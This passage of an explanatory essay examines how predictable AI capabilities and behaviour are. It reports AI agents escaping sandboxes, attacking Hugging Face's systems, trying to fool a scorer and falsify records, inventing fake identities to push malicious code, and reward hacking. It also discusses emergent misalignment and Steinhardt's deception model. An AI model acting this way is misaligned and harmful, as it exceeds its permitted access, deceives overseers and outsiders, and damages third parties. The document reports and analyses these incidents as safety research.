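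The same report included a task on which a trend across model sizes reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and must say whether the decision was good, given the odds. The person sometimes wins a bad bet or loses a good one, so a model that judges by the result will answer wrongly. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did very well.

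### The wrong answers matter too

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice results are no easier to predict than programming results, even though the model only has to pick an option. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation of the text, but scorers compare only the listed options and mark the model correct only if the right one has the highest probability.

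Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the three wrong ones 5%, 3% and 2%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 20% but one of the wrong options 25%, so it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of every option will change, not just the correct one.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how the scoring method affects the link between training compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they compared that probability only with those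 of the other options, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

The Brier score did not solve the problem, although in earlier work on emergence as a mirage it had made some apparent jumps disappear. A measure can change smoothly with model size and still be hard to predict. But the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to change together as compute increased, so the researchers thought it might be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers too.

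### Eighteen tasks out of 46

To find out how often the second step works, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, or got better and then worse. On the rest, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in a way that would have been hard to extrapolate.

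The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups both used, and found quite different results on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one group's models but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared in the other group's results, which covered a wider range.

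Even the choice of text used to measure loss could change the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training dataset seemed better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A company that compares two datasets this way could choose the wrong one for its large model.

The 39% figure applies to one collection of models and tasks, not to language models in general. Lourie and colleagues also limited their conclusion to current practice and acknowledged that better techniques might overcome the difficulties. Still, the tasks and datasets were well known, and a forecaster who assumed a smooth curve for each task would have been wrong more often than right.

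### A simple law under controlled conditions

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results later the same year. They left out the loss and fitted the score directly to compute:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*,

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* the training compute, and *A* and *α* constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute halves −log *Q*, and that the smallest model gets 1% right.

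| Compute, compared with the smallest model | −log *Q* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% |

The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, although its formula has only two constants. Someone who knew the formula could predict the rapid rise from the slow start.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by more than 4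 points. The researchers attributed the difference to errors that build up from one step to the next.

Much of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues comes from what each group held fixed. The Apple researchers trained their own models using one design and one data mixture, and for the main test they kept the ratio of training text to parameters constant. They also fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues reused models others had trained on various datasets, and they counted a task as irregular if its scores showed no trend or rose suddenly. Lourie and colleagues would therefore count a task that small models cannot do at all as evidence against predictability, while the Apple researchers would leave it out of the fit.

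When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on web text alone, the law still worked on eight tasks, but the models did no better than chance at mathematics and programming. The researchers said the law depends on the data and the training method, and becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs between tasks. Such a law is useful to a company that controls its own training and plans a somewhat larger model. A regulator trying to predict the abilities of several companies' models, without knowing their data or methods, is closer to the situation that Lourie and colleagues studied.

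Poor tuning of small models may explain some of the irregular results. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They predicted loss, not task scores, and their largest model had only 268 million parameters. They also warned that small errors still build up when researchers extrapolate.

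Instead of choosing a formula, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of many training runs to learn the different ways in which scores develop. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. A standard curve had an average error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers had given it the true future losses. The network also gave a range for each prediction, which was meant to contain the result 80% of the time and did so 78% of the time. These are good results, but they mostly concern how one model will improve as its training continues, which is easier than predicting the abilities of a much larger model that nobody has started to train.

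### Abilities that small models do not have yet

All these methods need scores that have begun to rise, so they fail for an ability that no existing model has. Researchers have tried making the task easier for small models and then estimating how models would score without that help.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained models further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the ability appears in weaker models, and training on more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. The researchers measured this shift and extrapolated from it to estimate the loss at which a model given only a few examples in its prompt would begin to succeed.

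Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.3 in models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, at 2.2 with 1,000 examples and at 2.1 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the loss at which the ability appears falls by 0.1. If this pattern continues, a model given only about four examples will need a loss of 1.8. An ordinary scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

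Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using partly trained copies of open models. They predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which each ability appears. In the best cases, they used models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability. They chose abilities that larger models already had, so they could check their predictions. A developer trying to predict a new ability would not know whether it was one of these best cases.

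Giving models hints has worked over a much larger range. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the worked solution to each problem, either by showing only the beginning or by hiding some of the words. Scores rose smoothly as the models saw more of the solution, even for models that solved almost nothing without help. On GSM8K, for example, models in one family scored near zero without hints until they had about 10^22 operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

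Showing a model more of the solution had roughly the same effect as giving it more compute. Suppose that showing another fifth of the solution raises small models' scores as much as ten times the compute would. If a small model reaches a certain score with three fifths of the solution, a model with 1,000 times the compute should reach that score with no hint. The researchers fitted a single curve to compute and hints together, then set the hint to zero to predict how larger models would score without hints.

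Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, researchers predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of its true score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, using hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

The thousandfold result depended on a stronger kind of hint, in which a second model that had been given the full solution influenced each word the small model wrote. The result also depended on training several copies of most of the small models from different random starting points. With only one copy of each, the average error over a series of such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits the earlier finding that chance affects when an ability appears. It is unclear how widely the result applies,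 because only one of the five model families was a true series trained on the same data for this type of comparison.

### Rare outputs

A model's behaviour can also surprise its developers after release because many more people use it. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a company that tests 10,000 requests will probably not see one, but a service that handles a billion requests will produce about 1,000 such answers.

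In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to predict harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test request would produce a given harmful output, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as the sample got larger. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 10 million chance of producing the output, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million requests will have a one in 100 chance.

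They reported successful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled. The method predicts what the same model will do when more people use it, so it cannot show what a larger model will do. It also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but people deliberately trying to get harmful answers may send requests unlike any in the sample.

### How far ahead the methods reach

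| Method | What it predicts | Furthest reported success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 | Success on programming problems that small models sometimes solve | About 1,000 times the compute |
| Direct law | Scores that have already risen above guessing | 6.7 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning | The loss at which an ability appears | 4 times the compute, in some cases |
| Hints | Scores on problems that small models almost never solve | 1,000 times the compute, on one benchmark |
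| Extremes of a sample | Rare outputs of the same model | About 1,000 times as many requests |

Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months and a thousandfold increase a little over four years. A company might therefore be able to use fine-tuning to anticipate the abilities of its next model, and hints to anticipate those of several generations if the GSM8K result holds for other abilities. But apart from OpenAI's forecast, the tests with larger models used models that already existed, and the researchers could keep the data and design the same, whereas companies would probably change both over four years.

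### Forecasts for AI agents

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts, which others could check later, of how well AI agents would perform on benchmarks. Agents are systems that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. Companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so the researchers used release dates to predict each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They then used the rating to predict the model's benchmark scores.

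They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple set of tools and for agents whose developers had worked hard to get the best results. They expected that by January 2026 the simple agents would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and the best agents would solve 87%. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, they expected 55% and 66%.

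The 87% forecast was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and nobody had reported a much higher score by January. The forecast for simple agents was much too low, since models with little more than a command line had passed 70% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The Cybench forecasts also seem to have been too low. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it allowed ten attempts at each challenge, which makes the comparison less exact.

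The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have missed partly because the test was faulty. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a good enough agent could score 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which Epoch AI discusses in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have lost up to 16 points on those problems alone. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores. It is hard to tell whether a 6-point error on such a benchmark comes from the forecast or the test.

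Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had relied mostly on models that improved through more training on text, while developers were starting to train models to reason at length before answering. They predicted that agents would score 0.73 in January 2026 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks on which 1 is the level of a human expert. Their 95% range for when agents would reach 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning.

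Improvements in later stages of training can also break a trend based on initial training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of initial compute. They drew a line that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the line without more initial compute.

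### What researchers still dispute

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will emerge. They also wrote that experts disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, and that it is too early to tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report was published before the work on hints, which is promising but covers only a few benchmarks.

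One of their examples shows why more accurate curves may not be enough. Models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step, without anyone having to train a larger model. A developer who tested small models with the old instructions and extended the trend would have missed this improvement, however good the formula. To predict such changes, researchers would also have to anticipate how people will use a model.

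Correctly forecasting a benchmark score would also leave much unknown about what a model can do in ordinary use, because researchers know little about how the two are related. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may score 90% on a programming benchmark without being able to build working software.

All of these methods also need a test for an ability that someone has already named. Researchers need examples of a task to fine-tune a small model on it. They usually need correct solutions to give hints, and those may not exist for problems that no person has solved. They also have to choose a rare harmful output before they can estimate its chance of appearing. A company worried that its next model might find flaws in banking software can build a test for that ability and run it on its small models first. If nobody has thought of the ability, the company may predict the next model's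 loss almost perfectly and still have no reason to test for that ability.

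## Behaviour that developers neither intended nor expected

A developer who has accurately measured a model's abilities may still not know how the model will use them. On a coding test, a model that can write good code may do so, or it may find a way to pass without it, depending on its training, instructions and available tools. Since 2025, experiments have produced unwanted behaviour that surprised the people who study it. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while taking tests of hacking ability.

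### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want. The change came from a little narrow training rather than an increase in scale, so "emergent" doesn't have Steinhardt's sense here.

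In a control experiment, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it as material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version mostly gave normal answers. So the flaws alone did not cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

Most answers were still harmless. Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of responses to 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Others have since reproduced the effect with different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on medical, financial or sports advice and asked each model 168 unrelated questions, eight times each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

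Few researchers seem to have expected this. Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in 2025, wrote that a survey of experts before Betley's paper came out showed that the result was highly unexpected.

A misalignment rate of about 5% is weak evidence that malicious data caused the misalignment, because harmless data can produce a similar rate. Researchers usually have another language model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. In one common scheme, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* (2026), a critical paper on this field, applied the scheme to models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.5% did. Another group had found 4.0% with deliberately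 insecure code. However, harmless data did not produce rates near 30% in these tests.

Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), also object that training on narrow data alone is a poor stand-in for how developers train real models. They recommend mixing in ordinary data.

### How narrow training spreads

According to the leading explanation, language models learn to imitate many characters because they learn from text by and about all sorts of people. Later training makes one of these characters, a helpful assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on flawed code then makes the model act more like a character who would write such code.

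A calculation about a human programmer shows why the security course might make a difference. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and leave an unmentioned flaw in half their programs, while honest programmers do so in 2% of theirs. If one program by an unknown programmer has such a flaw, the probability that he is malicious rises from 1% to 20%. A second flawed program raises it to 86%. But if a teacher asked for flawed code, honest and malicious programmers would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

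Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the explanation inside OpenAI's models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that resembled misaligned characters. They could use the most influential pattern, a "toxic persona", to predict whether a model would show the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

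*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether such patterns cause the misalignment. When the researchers removed a small set of them throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the same patterns to a model without fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. The harmful character was therefore available in the model before it was trained on flawed code.

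In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on answers in a villain's voice may therefore matter more than training on text about villains.

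The explanation may also be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data brings out a different character and also damages the way the model represents characters in general. The researchers tested this by having models from four families fill in a questionnaire about morality while playing different people.

Anyone who could fine-tune a model could have discovered emergent misalignment without these explanations, by asking the fine-tuned model a few unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. That makes it hard to call the effect unforeseeable, although researchers had to know about it before they could look for such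 a signal.

### Steinhardt's predictions of 2023

In early 2023, Steinhardt tried to predict some of the qualitative changes he had claimed AI would undergo. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* used two rules. The first was that an ability that would lower a model's training loss will probably appear in later models even if current ones hardly show it. The second was that complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more data. Steinhardt admitted that the first rule fitted some earlier surprises, such as arithmetic, better than others, such as step-by-step reasoning.

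From these rules he derived two worrying possibilities. One was deception, which he defined as fooling a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent. The other was optimisation, which means choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. He gave a probability of more than 50% that both would lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.

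He also explained why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose a supervisor rates answers from 1 to 7. An honest answer gets 6, a deceptive one that goes unnoticed gets 6.5, and one that the supervisor catches gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability *q*, it pays when

6.5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 6,

which means that *q* must be greater than about 0.91. A model that could deceive the supervisor 90% of the time would earn more by being honest, and one that could do so 92% of the time would earn more by deceiving. In practice *q* varies between questions, so he expected a steep rise, not a perfect switch.

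The general prediction has come true. By August 2026 OpenAI was describing reward hacking as present in all current leading language models. It reviewed the training of one research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program it could test but not see. It gained access to where the program was stored and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

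Predicting reward hacking was not very daring, however. OpenAI had published an example years earlier, Steinhardt cited experiments that had produced it, and he gave no date for when it would become common. His more specific ideas are a better test. For instance, he suggested that a system with internet access might open fake accounts on a forum, post an answer there and cite it as independent evidence. He also noted that a prompt can bring out a harmful character in a language model. This comes close to the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, but he did not suggest that training on flawed code could have the same effect.

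### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called this ability a "step-change" over earlier models. They were especially concerned that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

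*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at finding security flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. So Anthropic did not aim for this skill, but people may still have expected it. Looking for security flaws is much the same work as looking for ordinary bugs, and Steinhardt's first rule suggests that training for one will improve the other. Anthropic also tested for the skill before announcing the model, so it probably thought the skill was possible.

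The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The direction of change was therefore clear, and the surprise was mostly in the size and timing of the step.

Claude Mythos's behaviour was harder to predict than its abilities. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, describes a test in which the model was apparently instructed to break out of a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and contact a researcher. It did both, then published details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's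 staff were using the model internally, after a 24-hour review meant to catch such problems. Nearly all the severe cases involved earlier versions of the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test on at least tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

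The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had turned an internal software service into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

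Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Steinhardt's calculation suggests why. On an ordinary task, an honest attempt can score 6, so deception has a higher expected score only if it nearly always works. On an impossible task, an honest attempt and a detected deception both score 1, so deception has a higher expected score at any success rate above zero. Training on too many impossible tasks could therefore encourage a model to attempt deception long before it can deceive well. That pattern would be less clear-cut than the sudden switch Steinhardt described, and perhaps easier to notice.

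The attack took a very strange form. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to every task, but the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, the agents spent most of the attack on Hugging Face trying to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

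Even people who knew about the attack misjudged its purpose. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report describes the attack in much the same way. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had assumed the same, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists this among five things she got wrong before she saw the evidence. She also had not expected so many agents, so much communication between them, their readiness to spoil their own results to help the others, or their efforts to falsify records of what they had done.

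Cotra's list separates what experts knew from what they did not. She knew that agents cheat on tests, but six months earlier a typical known case was a single agent editing a test so that its program would pass.

OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This resembles what Perrow expected of complex, tightly coupled systems. But OpenAI had evidence of these ingredients beforehand, as its own chronology shows:

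- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file. Others soon began to do the same.
- By 26 May agents had used the same service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The staff on duty advised that the run need not stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI closed the security hole that they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
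- On 8 July agents set up a new message board by another method and used a different security hole to reach the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant.

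METR's account has limits. The records were so long that the investigators needed AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out misleading analysis. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report.

### Fake identities in a British test

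OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had done real harm.

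The agent's behaviour closely resembles Steinhardt's 2023 example, since both involve fake accounts that make a claim look independently supported. But Steinhardt imagined a system trying to please the person who rates its answers, while this agent was trying to get past a stranger who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt also failed, so a model can try deception before it is good at it.

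AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to succeed within them. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour, and it still does not know how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional test.

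### The kind and the instance

These cases suggest a compromise in the argument about prediction. People may be able to foresee what kind of thing will go wrong, but not when or where it will happen, or what form it will take.

| Case | What someone had described beforehand | What nobody seems to have described |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | A prompt can bring out a harmful character | Training on flawed code does so on unrelated subjects |
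| Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities are improving rapidly | The size and date of the step |
| Hugging Face | Agents cheat on tests and leave notes for one another | Hundreds of agents attack a company to learn about a scorer |
| AISI's test | A system might use fake accounts to deceive people | The target, and the choice of a software project |

The compromise fits the last three cases well but emergent misalignment badly, because the survey suggests that experts did not expect even the general effect. Steinhardt's remark about harmful characters looks relevant now, but a reader in 2023 would have had trouble deriving a warning about insecure code from it.

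The compromise could also become true by definition. A critic who defines kinds of behaviour loosely enough can always find one that somebody foresaw, just as Knight could put any event into a class by defining similarity loosely enough. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls conduct like this "genie behavior". People have told stories for centuries about genies that grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. If those stories count as foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, then "foreseeing" is too broad a term to be of much use.

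A fairer test is whether the earlier description was specific enough to change what a careful developer would do. In the Hugging Face case, it was specific enough. A developer who expects agents to cheat can remove impossible tasks, cut off internet access completely and stop a run when agents start messaging each other, all without knowing which company they might attack. Steinhardt's example would likewise have given AISI a reason to restrict which websites its agents could post on.

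OpenAI's experience in early July shows why anticipating a kind of behaviour matters more for prevention than knowing the details of one instance. The company knew exactly how agents had got out in June and closed that route, but a day after the tests resumed, other agents found a new one. A general assumption that agents would keep looking for a way out might have given more protection.

Knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect is less helpful for judging how severe it will be. A developer who expected the cheating common in early 2026, in which one agent altered one test, might reasonably have accepted the risk, but would probably have stopped the run if anyone had predicted hundreds of agents and a break-in at another company. Cotra's mistakes were mostly about scale and ambition.

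### Rates and warnings

The figures do not support estimating rates from these incidents. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that used the message board, but only a few per cent at most of all the agents that OpenAI had launched. They also influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Agents that follow a few leaders provide much less information than the same number deciding separately. At least one agent refused to join, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

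AISI's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models. But most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Ordinary use is different again, because both organisations had switched off safeguards that customers' models normally have. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is encouraging, but the company tested its own product, and with so many users, some could still encounter a rare behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports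 that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These incidents show a pattern, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how often agents behaved properly or misbehaved unnoticed.

An incident cannot by itself prove that a harm was unforeseeable. Both organisations were surprised, but OpenAI had weeks of warnings and AISI had left internet access open, so poor precautions explain much of what happened. Hindsight can also easily make a harm seem more foreseeable than it was. The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious reason to stop the test because we know what happened two weeks later. To judge whether the staff on duty should have known, we would need to see how many similar alerts they had received that year and how many had led to nothing serious.

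## From unpredictability to risk, and from risk to caution

The original argument goes from the claim that advanced AI will have effects nobody can predict to the claim that some of those effects will be harmful, and from there to the conclusion that people should slow down. Each step needs a premise that the argument leaves out.

### Good and bad surprises

Bayer began selling aspirin as a painkiller in 1899. Decades later, researchers found that it helps to prevent heart attacks, and around 1980 they linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Nobody at Bayer had foreseen either effect. An inspector in 1899 who knew only that the drug would have unexpected effects could not have told whether they would do more good than harm.

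One general reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones is that an accidental change to something complicated that works is more likely to break it than improve it. Swapping two wires at random in a working radio, for example, will probably ruin it. But people don't have to accept every change that a technology brings. Doctors kept aspirin for heart patients and stopped giving it to children. This selection works as long as people notice the harm and can still act on it.

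Refusing a technology has unforeseen effects too. A country that banned aspirin in 1899 would have lost a treatment for heart patients and never known it. Histories of technology contain few such surprises because nobody can observe the benefits of a technology that was never made.

### Large impacts

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes several that might supply the missing premise. (An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the future.) One argues that AI will have very large effects on society, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Someone who can't predict what AI will do can still use this argument, because it depends only on the size of the effects.

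AI Impacts also raises the obvious objection that something can have a large effect without being a threat to humanity. Continuing to produce electricity, rather than stopping, has an enormous effect on the world, but nobody considers power companies a threat to humanity for that reason. AI is also a large bundle of technologies, and almost any bundle of technologies will have a large effect if it includes enough of them.

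The electricity example is a single harmless case, so it can't refute the second premise, which is about what generally happens. But it does show how weak that premise is. The premise would be true even if large effects only raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million, which would give nobody a reason to worry.

A longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), concludes more modestly that advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence, if people can influence it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that people living through the Industrial Revolution may have had no feasible way to improve its long-term effects. AI Impacts adds that judging by the size of the impact works better for dismissing trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, than for choosing between two causes that are both vaguely big.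 Someone who expects AI to be hugely beneficial could also accept the whole argument and try to speed AI up, so the argument gives a reason to pay attention to AI but not, by itself, a reason for caution.

### Powerful black boxes

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out an argument that comes closer to what is needed:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
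2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired effects.
4. If such systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

The third step gives a reason to expect bad surprises in particular. Training favours good behaviour only in the situations it covers. In other situations, nobody has selected the behaviour for anything, and a developer who doesn't know the mechanism behind it can't predict it.

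Grace and colleagues list two objections. The first is that the argument's first step may be false, because drug developers seem to rely a good deal on trial and error. Aspirin, for example, had been on sale for over seventy years when John Vane explained how it works. The second objection is that the argument has no premise about the size of the risk. It supports the claim that AI is unusually risky for a technology, but that risk could still be far too small to threaten humanity.

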